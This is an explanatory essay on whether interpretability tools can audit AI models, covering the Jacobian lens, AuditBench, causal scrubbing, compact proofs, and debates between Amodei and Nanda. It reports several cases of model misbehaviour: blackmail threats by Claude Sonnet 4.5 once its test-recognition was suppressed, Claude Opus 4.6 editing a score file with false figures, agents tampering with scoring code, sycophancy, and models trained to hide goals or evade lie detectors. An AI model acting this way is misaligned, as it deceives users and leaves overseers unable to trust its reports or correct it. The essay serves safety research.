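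Some of the examples came from audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, which had made its good behaviour hard to interpret. In a scenario that gave it a motive and the means for blackmail, it never attempted any, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words like these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. In another example, when a model trained to sabotage code received an ordinary programming request, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its answer, even where the code looked unremarkable. The lens showed no such words in an unmodified model.

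These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but they seem to matter most for deliberate reasoning, so the gap is less serious than it sounds. When the researchers removed the most active patterns throughout, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. A scheme that requires several steps of planning would probably have to use these patterns, at least if the model doesn't write the steps down.

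The lens might not reveal a bad habit. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and researchers swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French". The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote perfect Spanish. If training had made flattery or a political slant as automatic as grammar, the lens could miss it in the same way. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could at best show fragments of an idea like "prefers Russia's interests when discussing policy".

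### An outside review of the lens

The head of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team assessed the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer and two junior colleagues also tried to reproduce parts of the paper on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer was convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful, though approximate, access to it.

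The replication's detailed results were mixed. Experiments on several languages and on misspelt words worked, and swapping patterns weakly shifted the model's self-reports in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. In questions that need an intermediate fact, like the one about the spider, replacing the pattern for the final answer always worked better than replacing the pattern for the intermediate fact. This may only be because the directions for related words, such as "France" and "Paris", are similar. The reviewer instead attributed the result to the questions, which had to be easy enough for Qwen, and thought Anthropic's own data ruled out the similarity explanation.

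For auditing, the DeepMind reviewer rated the lens as good for suggesting hypotheses and weaker for confirming them. The reviewer was especially impressed that it produced telling words on a model with the same hidden aim as the one in the 2025 game, which had taken several researchers hours to find. However, training a model on a narrow subject may leave it representing that subject all the time, so a planted aim may show up more readily than a natural one. The reviewer also expected many false positives and questioned the blackmail result. Suppressing the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" may simply stop the model from writing those words, and it may then behave differently because it hasn't written that the scenario is fake. The reviewer still expected some real effect, because the original model had avoided blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

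Anthropic also gave the lens to an auditing agent. The agent did moderately better with it than with SAEs. In some settings it did about as well as with NLAs, but it was much worse at detecting reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) and unprompted switches of language. These comparisons are rough because NLAs helped determine what counted as the right answer. The lens also takes much less computation to make. Anthropic averaged across 1,000 texts, but ten work almost as well, and the reviewer's team built a lens for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors.

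### Audits of models before release

All these tests used problems that were planted or already known. A real audit before release may have no planted answer, so it is harder to tell what interpretability contributed. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, it contributed the targeted test with steering.

In the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead of the system. According to Anthropic, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. An auditor reading the model's actions would have caught the false figures anyway, so this isn't an example of interpretability finding a problem that would otherwise have been missed. The lens did add evidence about why the model acted as it did. It suggests that the model represented the edit as deceptive and wasn't just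 confused about the task, although "realistic" could have an innocent reading, such as an attempt to produce sensible numbers. The distinction could matter to the developers, since confusion and deceit may need different remedies.

### What the auditor has that the scientist lacks

An open-ended auditor doesn't know what the problem is, but she has a rough idea of what counts as one, which helps a lot. Team 1 won the game with a prompt whose only information about the flaw was the words "potentially concerning behaviors", and the revealing feature was among the 200 most active of many thousands. A scientist can't prompt Pleiades with "something about Alzheimer's that nobody knows yet". Words like "fraud" and "secretly" also stand out in a list of readouts in a way that "fragment length" doesn't.

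An auditor can usually test a suspicion within minutes. Once the auditors in the 2025 game had heard of the Oxford study, they could ask the model for the full list of quirks. An AuditBench agent that suspects special treatment for Anthropic researchers can claim to be one and see whether the model's answers change. By contrast, researchers still need to test the Alzheimer's finding in larger groups of patients.

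One confirmed problem is enough to delay a release or retrain the model, so an unreliable search can still be useful if it is easy to repeat. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent noticed that the model deferred to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs (about 27%). If each run had that chance independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of five runs would find the behaviour. Someone would then have to check up to 50 guesses, but checking them is easier than searching for the behaviour.

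Running the agent repeatedly doesn't help find a behaviour that it never triggers, and an average success rate can hide several such behaviours. An auditor is also less free than a scientist to settle for whatever turns up. Any new and true fact about Alzheimer's would have satisfied the Pleiades team, but finding a model's preference for chocolate in omelettes would matter very little to an auditor who had missed the same model's hidden loyalty.

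## What would it take to show that no problem remains?

Tom McGrath, chief scientist at Goodfire and first author of the study that looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, tried the Jacobian lens soon after Anthropic published it. The lens lists words that a model is likely to produce later. *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (Heaven, 2026) reports that McGrath welcomed the tool but warned that a model can contain things the lens doesn't show. He compared it to having an x-ray when you want a *Star Trek* tricorder, a fictional scanner that shows everything. "For auditing, you probably want more of a guarantee," he said.

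An auditor who wants to say that a model has no dangerous tendency is also making a claim about whatever her tools miss. Her claim has to hold for every problem of the kind she names, and on every input the model might receive. A scientist extracting knowledge from a model can succeed with an incomplete view, since one finding is enough. This difference is the strongest reason to think that auditing is harder than extracting knowledge.

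### Every problem, every input

If a model has ten problems and an auditor independently has a 90% chance of catching each one, her chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, she would need a 99.5% chance of catching each. She also doesn't know that there are ten, so after finding nine she can't tell that one is left.

A second auditor would help if her mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. The chance that both would miss a given problem would then be 1%, and the chance of catching all ten would rise to about 90%. But if both auditors use the same autoencoder, neither can read a feature that the autoencoder didn't learn.

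A clean result means little unless the search was likely to succeed. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an even chance that the model has some particular problem. If a search that catches such problems 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5),

or about 9%. With only ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent noticed that a model deferred to mistaken users in about 27% of its runs. One clean run at that rate would lower the chance from 50% to just 42%.

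The inputs cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the auditor tries 10,000 random inputs and sees no failure. If the model fails at a rate f, the probability of a clean run of n inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest f for which that probability is still 5%, which is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.03%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, she would need to test about 3 billion inputs without a failure.

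Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive in use and that someone would recognise a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures on 100 honeypot prompts, but it recognised many of them as tests. Even if it hadn't, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

An auditor who could test every possible input wouldn't need interpretability to check claims about what a model outputs. She can't do this for a language model, because if each token can be any of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. She therefore needs an argument that covers many inputs at once, which requires knowing something about how the model works.

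### Scrambling everything the explanation leaves out

Suppose the auditor has such an explanation. She believes the blood-test network predicts disease from the ratio of two proteins and nothing else. Removing the direction for hospital identity would test only one alternative she happened to think of. Causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests her claim that the network uses nothing else.

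She runs the network on one patient's sample but replaces its activations with activations from other patients' samples. If an activation carries the protein ratio according to her explanation, its replacement must come from a patient with the same ratio. All other replacements can come from any patient. If the explanation is complete, the network should predict about as well as before. If the network also uses the hospital's identity, the replacements will mix activations from different hospitals and the accuracy will drop, even if she never thought about hospitals.

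One way to score the result is to measure how much of the network's advantage over guessing survives the scrambling. If the network is normally right 90% of the time, the scrambled network 70%, and guessing 50%, the explanation accounts for half of the advantage.

This comes much closer to providing assurance than testing one suspicion does, but the score is an average. If the network uses an improper shortcut on one sample in 100,000, a test on 10,000 samples will probably miss it. The explanation could then get a perfect score and still omit the shortcut, which is what the auditor most wanted to know about.

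### Proofs about a very small network

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a network into a proof about its accuracy.

Their network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which sets how much the network takes from each input token. Its dimensions imply about 8,300 parameters. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average these were right on 99.92% of inputs.

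They found that the networks use a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

The theorem they wanted has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where M(t) is the network's answer to the input t, l is the correct answer, f is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over all inputs equally. The proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program never gives a number above the true accuracy. There are two easy but unhelpful ways to do this. The program can always output zero, or it can run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them, and report the exact accuracy.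 The researchers looked for something in between.

They first showed that if such a network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on every input related to them. This cut the computation by a factor of about four million. To shorten the proofs further, they relied on more of their explanation and assumed the worst case for whatever it left out. The table gives some results, averaged over the 151 networks.

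| Approach | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of attention to skip more cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two components with cheap approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

(The last row's method saves hardly any work on a network this small. Its advantage is that the work grows more slowly as networks get larger.)

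When the explanation fitted a network more closely, the proof gave a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. The bound can therefore be used to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this use.

These bounds offer weak assurance, though. A bound of 95.3% allows for nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs, although the networks got only about 13,000 wrong on average. The bound of 28.3% is even weaker, although the networks it covers are almost always right.

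### How small uncertainties add up

The bounds are loose because a worst-case argument has to cover combinations that never happen. Suppose two parts of a network each add to a score, and the network is right if the total is positive. On half the inputs, the first part adds 5 and the second adds −2. On the other half, the first adds −1 and the second adds 4. The total is always 3. But a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets −1 − 2 = −3, so it can't show that the network is ever right.

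Gross and colleagues avoided some of this loss by moving the predictable share of one part's contribution into the other before taking the minimum. In one version of the proof, this raised the bound from 35% to 70%. It worked because they knew how the two parts varied together, but they lacked such knowledge for other parts. When they approximated each of several matrices and assumed that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the theorem gave no useful bound on accuracy.

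They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across a network. If so, better interpretability would not fix the problem. A researcher could understand everything in the network that has an explanation and still be unable to prove much, because the rest is noise, and she has to allow for the possibility that its errors might add up. This network has one layer and lacks some standard components of language models, so the problem is probably worse in a real one.

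The theorem also requires a formal definition of success. Such a definition exists for a task like outputting the largest number, but nobody has written a formula for "never deceives the user". So even if a method worked on large models, the auditor would have to specify each kind of problem herself, and she would still face the difficulty of listing problems she hasn't thought of.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

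Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case. Suppose 10,000 small errors each shift a score by 0.01, up or down. The total is 100 if they all point the same way, but usually around 1 if they are unrelated. An argument that treats errors as unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise gives a much more useful answer, though it isn't a proof. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the compact proofs, has worked on making this kind of argument precise.

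The centre has also worked on estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in random tests. In 2024 two of its researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, compared methods for doing this on small language models. One was importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour and then corrects for having done so. With n inputs x drawn from a distribution Q, the estimate is

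(1/n) Σ F(x) · P(x)/Q(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the model misbehaves on x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts that contain a certain word, and the word occurs in one prompt in 100,000. The overall rate is one in ten million, or about 100 cases in a billion uses. An auditor who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly see none. If all 10,000 contain the word, she will see about 100 cases, and dividing their 1% rate by 100,000 gives the overall rate.

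Her estimate depends on her having found the word. If a second word also triggers the behaviour and her search misses it, the estimate will be too low, and she will not be able to tell from the calculation.

The other approach needs no examples of the behaviour. It measures how the model's internal scores vary on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the extreme values that would produce the behaviour. If a score follows a bell curve and the behaviour requires a value five standard deviations above the average, the behaviour has a probability of about three in ten million. But if the auditor has underestimated the standard deviation by a tenth, the true probability is nearly ten times higher. The auditor is also mostly guessing at the shape of the curve that far from the average.

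Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain random sampling, and that importance sampling did better. This is a little disappointing for interpretability, because importance sampling is essentially a clever search for bad inputs, while extrapolation relies on the model's internals.

*AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, a post from January 2026, gives some idea of how far there is to go. Networks that find the largest of four numbers have more than five times as many parameters, and researchers understand them fairly well, so small size doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to explain. It is also possible that few people have tried very hard to explain the AlgZoo models. Hollinsworth and colleagues got useful deception probes out of a model with 397 billion parameters, so a targeted audit is feasible on a model more than 250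 million times the size of networks that nobody has fully explained.

### Hidden structure elsewhere in the network

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who argues for aiming at full understanding, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anybody can devise. Researchers therefore have to measure progress with weaker metrics. For example, his team's recent circuits pass a test that replaces everything outside the circuit with its average value over the training text, which he notes is less demanding than full causal scrubbing.

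Gao regards the zero as an opportunity, since researchers with unbeaten metrics can tell whether their field is improving. The standard is all-or-nothing, so researchers can score zero and still know a lot. But assurance is also close to an all-or-nothing standard, so the zero is the relevant score for judging it.

The first commenter under Gao's post questions whether full understanding is a coherent goal. No one could hold all the detail of a large model in her head, and the commenter argues that it doesn't help to aim instead for being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. To answer even one question perfectly, a person would have to argue that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates her answer, and for that she needs all the detail again. The commenter used to be more hopeful about settling for answers that are probably right, but now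 thinks that networks make this hard in practice too. One reason is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, so that the removed part looks less important than it was.

The objection seems right about answers of "no", though one clear example is still enough for a "yes". Suppose the auditor removes the direction for hospital identity from the blood-test network and the predictions stay the same. The network might hold the same information in a second place and use that copy instead. So even in a targeted audit, a finding of "absent" is, strictly speaking, a claim about the whole network.

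One demanding way around the objection is to limit the damage that the unexplained parts of a model could do, so that an auditor doesn't have to understand them. Gross and colleagues assumed that whatever they couldn't explain in their networks would do as much harm as possible, and still proved a bound. They didn't show that the networks contained no hidden structure. For now, such bounds are too loose to be useful on models much larger than toy ones.

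### Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts

Some people in the field still expect interpretability to become reliable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the company aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bets that a true "MRI for AI", a scan that diagnoses problems even in very advanced models, will exist within five to ten years.

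He reported that Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

Because Anthropic's goal is to catch only "most" problems, an audit that reliably catches nine out of ten would meet it, and a model that starts with ten problems would usually still have one. Amodei hopes for more than this in places. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by stumbling on it, and he suggests that looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. That would be a fairly pure form of assurance, because it would cover every input.

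Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, published a reply within weeks. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that tests of outputs have deep flaws, but objects that people often forget to ask whether interpretability has equally deep ones. They reason that a deceptive AI can fake its words but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts, so safety must depend on reading the thoughts.

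He thinks it does. Superposition and the errors in existing tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if models weren't hiding anything. He also doubts that anyone can prove a negative. A researcher who finds no sign of deception might simply have missed it, and it isn't clear whether she would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule that out.

Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than their titles make them seem. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and his post is mainly about systems far more intelligent than people. A tool that caught 90% of the problems in today's models would satisfy Amodei but fall well short of Nanda's standard. Nanda later added a note saying he had first attributed a stronger claim to Amodei than Amodei's essay makes.

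Amodei's goal looks ambitious with 2027 only a few months away. In AuditBench, the most successful tool, which didn't use the model's internals, led the agent to the right answer only 58% of the time. The agent was weak and the tools have improved since, but that result is barely "most" and not yet "reliably".

Nanda makes one large exception to his pessimism. He says he can't predict what would happen if huge numbers of capable AI systems worked on interpretability, perhaps inspecting every SAE feature in detail. That would solve the shortage of labour, but it wouldn't help with features that the SAE missed unless the systems also invented better tools.

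A commenter on Nanda's post suggested leaving out the part of a model that researchers don't understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that 99.9%, and any deception in the rest would no longer matter. But another commenter, citing causal scrubbing results, estimated that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model that it tries to explain. Another reply warned that researchers may not fully understand the part they keep. An autoencoder's reconstruction includes the exact strength of each feature, and those numbers could carry information that is missing from the labels. Thousands of individually sensible rules could also combine in ways nobody expected.

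GPT-4 also performed much worse when it ran on its autoencoder's reconstruction, and few companies would accept that loss for a model that was still only partly understood.

### One layer among several

Safety may not need assurance from interpretability at all. Nanda concludes that developers should build a portfolio of imperfect defences, with interpretability as one of them. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours about reading AI minds, he said that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and doesn't expect anything else to either.

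Several imperfect checks could together meet a standard that none of them meets alone. Suppose an audit, a monitor that reads the model's actions, and a set of probes each miss 10% of dangerous problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of these problems escape all three, which matches Nanda's suggested standard.

Interpretability could provide evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. One step might be that the model probably has no hidden aim, another that a monitor would probably notice if it acted on one, and a third that its permissions limit the harm it could do in the meantime. The audit then has to support only the first step, and only to a stated degree. Amodei expected scans of models' internals to become a key part of testing the most capable models before release. He also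 thought it was too early for governments to mandate these scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

One commenter on Nanda's post would ask for even less. The commenter argues that a nearly aligned model will either fake its good behaviour or help its developers improve the next model, so developers only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. This replaces assurance with something like a targeted audit. The argument assumes that every dangerous model is deceptive. Another commenter disputes this, arguing that a model could do great harm while sincerely believing that it was helping.

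The portfolio argument is a good reason to keep working on imperfect tools, but it assumes that interpretability won't show that no problem remains, which is the main point about difficulty. The developer also still has to make a universal claim, that each problem is caught by at least one layer rather than that the audit catches them all. This is easier to achieve, but it still covers problems nobody has thought of.

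The claim also depends heavily on the layers missing different problems. Suppose that each of the three still misses 10% of problems, but that half of those misses are the same for all three. Then slightly over 5% of problems escape every layer, about 50 times as many as if the layers failed independently. Nanda hopes that interpretability will make different mistakes from other methods because it uses different evidence. The results so far are mixed. Steering revealed something about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its behaviour on the honeypot prompts had not. But on AuditBench's hardest models, no tool of either kind did much better than ordinary chat, roughly as one would expect if the layers missed the same problems.

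## How can a result be checked, and what if the model resists?

If several safeguards can miss the same problem, a developer needs to find out how much each one misses. Scientists often don't need to know this about their own methods. Once the Alzheimer's researchers suspected that fragment length predicts the disease, they could test the idea on a second cohort without using Pleiades, so the autoencoder's reliability no longer mattered.

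### Findings, faults and clean results

A claim extracted from a model is about the world, so people can check it with an experiment, with data kept out of the analysis or, in mathematics, with a proof. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that scientific models are a good place to test interpretability tools, because their training data usually come from measurements of the physical world. Researchers can compare what the tools find with what those measurements have already established.

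Daniel Filan proposed a similar test in a later review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of the Go endgame, so someone could look for that theory inside a Go program and know whether she had found it. As far as Filan knew, nobody had done this, and nobody had learned anything new about Go from the internals of such programs, although players had learned a lot from their moves. He couldn't tell whether this was for lack of trying.

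An auditor can also test a suspected problem directly by trying to make the model show it. If a feature suggests that a chatbot favours one company's products, the auditor can ask the chatbot for recommendations. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that behaviour is probably the only evidence that would persuade people to take strong and expensive action. It also warns that a researcher who optimises hard enough might make any model look misaligned. An auditor who tries thousands of prompts, or steers the model hard enough, may produce a bad action that has little to do with how the model normally behaves. This is why the random directions in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests were an important control.

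Behaviour is less useful for determining a model's motives. A model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities may be unable to do the task or may be failing on purpose, and *Misalignment classifiers* points out that the transcript can look the same in both cases. Leo Gao cites scheming as a question that behaviour can't easily settle, and thinks that understanding the mechanism would help most with such questions. That seems right, but it means the auditor most needs the readout where she has the least independent evidence to check it against.

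A clean audit is even harder to check, because the only test of "nothing is wrong" is more auditing. How to interpret the result depends on the test's sensitivity, the share of real problems it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate from a test with 60% sensitivity to the same pass rate from a test with 99% sensitivity. If neither test raises false alarms, the real failure rates are 5% and about 3%, respectively. When a test finds no failures in n inputs, the usual upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate becomes 3/(sn), where s is the sensitivity. An auditor needs to know s to use this formula, and she can only measure it with models known to have the problem.

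### Knowing the answer in advance

Researchers can make such models themselves. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes a model trained to slip the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics and to deny having any hidden goal. It reveals the goal only when given a password. Its makers can check an auditor's guess immediately, as in Olah's auditing game.

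Results from extraction take longer to check. To find out whether a blood marker predicts Alzheimer's years ahead, researchers have to take samples from healthy people and wait for some of them to become ill. This slows down both the discoveries and improvements to the tools. If one tool leads to success in 50% of attempts and a new one in 60%, researchers need nearly 400 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. AuditBench included over 11,000 audits, but no laboratory is going to follow up 800 candidate biomarkers just to compare two interpretability tools. Researchers could instead score the tools on how well they recover known biology, though a tool that is good at this may be no better at finding something new.

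Participants at a FAR.AI workshop in February 2026 proposed around 30 ways to evaluate lie detectors, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). They gave the highest rating to a contest with a planted problem, in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task without setting off the other team's monitor. They gave low ratings to transcripts of models that had simply been told to deceive, which they considered too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

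Scores on planted problems can look more precise than they are. AuditBench's thousands of audits covered only 14 behaviours. Extra runs give a better estimate of how often an agent finds those 14, but they reveal little about how often it would find other behaviours.

### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

One reason for doubt is that narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises the more basic problem that researchers often can't be sure they have planted what they intended.

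The three authors, all at Google DeepMind, want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a response to the name, which would not count. The authors compare the model to a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could find out by watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. With a language model, researchers can vary the prompt to change what the model believes about its situation, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

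Testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes, which isn't simple. When a plausible prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief. With less plausible prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, asking the model to stop roleplaying almost always worked. A test that counts the Qwen answers as lies would mark a detector wrong for correctly classifying them as honest.

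Training a belief into a model doesn't avoid the difficulty. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that training on fake documents sometimes implants the intended belief and sometimes doesn't. The easiest way to check whether the training worked is to ask the model, but researchers lose that check if they have also trained it to hide the belief. They can partly address this by choosing beliefs that affect what the model does as well as what it says about itself.

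Some natural problems are much easier to label. In examples collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, agents tampered with the code that scored their work instead of improving their solutions. *Misalignment classifiers* counts these as knowing violations because the agents could later report that they had broken the specification. Another example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Goodfire notes that some expert testers had thought the model felt "off" before its release, but that the problem became clear only from users' reports. Auditors could practise on old versions of such models, since people now know what was wrong with them.

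Strategic deception has no comparable collection of trusted cases. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in natural settings. They argued that nobody could currently show that a detector trained on simple lies worked on strategic ones, though they didn't claim it would fail. They added that developers would want that evidence before pausing a release because of an alarm.

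This uncertainty greatly affects how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a problem. In the earlier example, a clean search with 90% sensitivity lowered it from 50% to about 9%. But if the auditor measured that 90% on planted problems, and the search catches only half of the natural ones, the chance falls only to about 33%.

### Training on a readout

In 2019, Olah argued for auditing on the condition that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Even if it isn't, a readout can become less reliable because of how developers use it.

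Suppose a detector's score is s = h + e, where h is the model's true honesty and e is the detector's error, all measured from their averages. If h and e are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, the best estimate of h is s/2. A developer who picks the model with the highest score should therefore expect half of its lead over the average score to be error. Training on the score is riskier, because it adjusts the whole network in whatever direction raises s, and an increase in e raises s as much as an equal increase in h.

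*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post from March 2025, explains the difference between selection and training with a story about Bob, who wants to find a French speaker. If he asks passers-by to translate a phrase on the spot, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If he instead puts up a poster that gives the phrase and offers a million pounds for a translation, the first person to walk past will look it up, so Bob learns nothing about whether that person speaks French.

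The formula for the share of a probe's alarms that are real also gives the share of passing models that are aligned, meaning they have the aims their developers intended. The numbers in the table are invented, and 90% of aligned models pass in every row.

| How developers used the detector | Aligned models | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Aligned share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
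| Only to select finished models | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| In training, which made more models aligned | 90% | 10% | 82% | 99% |
| In training, which taught misaligned models to pass | 50% | 74% | 82% | 55% |

Both kinds of training lead to the same pass rate, so a developer can't tell from the detector's results alone which one was used. Keeping the detector out of training doesn't guarantee a good result either. The post concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, selecting the models that pass raises the aligned share to only 2%.

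*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects to treating training measures and validation measures as entirely separate, because very few things a developer might train on are completely unrelated to alignment. Some measures are more useful for training than for validation, and how well the developer can still measure alignment depends on which ones are kept out of training. For example, telling apart the last two rows of the table would require a second detector that wasn't used in training and didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

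*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that real training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. When the researchers compared different answers to one question, the detector's scores depended mostly on whether the answer was true, but also somewhat on incidental cues, an error that training can exploit.

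FAR.AI is fairly hopeful that ordinary training won't corrupt readouts of a model's internals. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that a model could learn to answer "No" automatically when asked if it is misaligned, but that a more strategic deceiver has to keep its story consistent, so it probably represents both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving. The model also needs many of its representations to do its work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. And typical training puts more pressure on outputs than on internals. These reasons are sensible, but the last no longer applies once developers reward a model for its probe score. FAR.AI accepts that models might learn to hide information from a probe, and participants in its workshop called robustness to such training pressure a major research question.

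A probe can fail even when the model isn't hiding anything. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case of the problem that Marks raised, in which the training examples can't separate two possible signs. If a probe's examples all come from conversations in which the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is always the one the task calls for. When the task calls for a lie instead, the probe may score the lie as true although the model still represents the truth. Better training examples could fix this, whereas a model that had learned to evade the probe would be a much more serious problem.

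### Whether a microscope would be safe to read

Knowledge extraction might seem to avoid the problem of a model that resists, because nothing in the training of a network that predicts disease from blood rewards it for misleading the people who read its activations. In the comments under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes said that the important safety feature of a microscope AI is that it doesn't model the consequences of its outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. An agent needs such a model, since even vacuuming a floor requires predicting what the motors will do. Olah agreed that training a system to act by rewarding it raises many more concerns about accidents than training it to predict.

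Other commenters weren't sure the distinction was valid. Gurkenglas argued that an oracle, a system built to answer questions, needs some incentive to answer usefully, while a microscope "cannot help but understand". Ofer replied that a microscope also has to be trained, and that training a model to predict the next word looks much like giving it an incentive to answer. He thought a system counts as a microscope because of how people use it after training, so they should build one only with safe training procedures. Byrnes considered it an open question whether any safe procedure could produce a sufficiently intelligent model of the world. He suggested that even a system trained only to predict might leave manipulative traps for the people who inspect it.

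Gurkenglas proposed training the system on an abstract game and telling it almost nothing about the world, so that it couldn't design an attack aimed at people. AlphaZero, which learned only from chess, comes close to this. Byrnes answered that such a system might be safer but would be far less useful because, for example, it wouldn't understand the cause of Alzheimer's.

The exchange was speculative, and the worry is about systems far more capable than those researchers have extracted knowledge from so far. Extraction also has a defence that auditing lacks, since a false biomarker should fail in new patients whether the model was mistaken or misleading. A model that concealed most of what it knew could also still yield one finding. The defence is weaker for designs that people intend to use. A new protein might work as promised but have a harmful effect that nobody tested for. If researchers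 have reason to distrust the model that suggested it, they need to show that it has no such effect, which is as hard as providing the assurance an auditor would like to give.

### Flaws that don't fight back

When a flaw is an ordinary bug, an audit finding can be easier to check than extracted knowledge. *When is misalignment just a bug* argues that misalignment overlaps a good deal with ordinary bugs, though strategic deception is "not bug-like". The invented blood-test network's reliance on a slow courier is an ordinary bug. The network doesn't change its behaviour because someone suspects it, and the hospital can test the suspicion by sending half of each sample by a faster courier and comparing the predictions, which might take a week. If the same network had found a new early marker of the disease, confirming it could take years.

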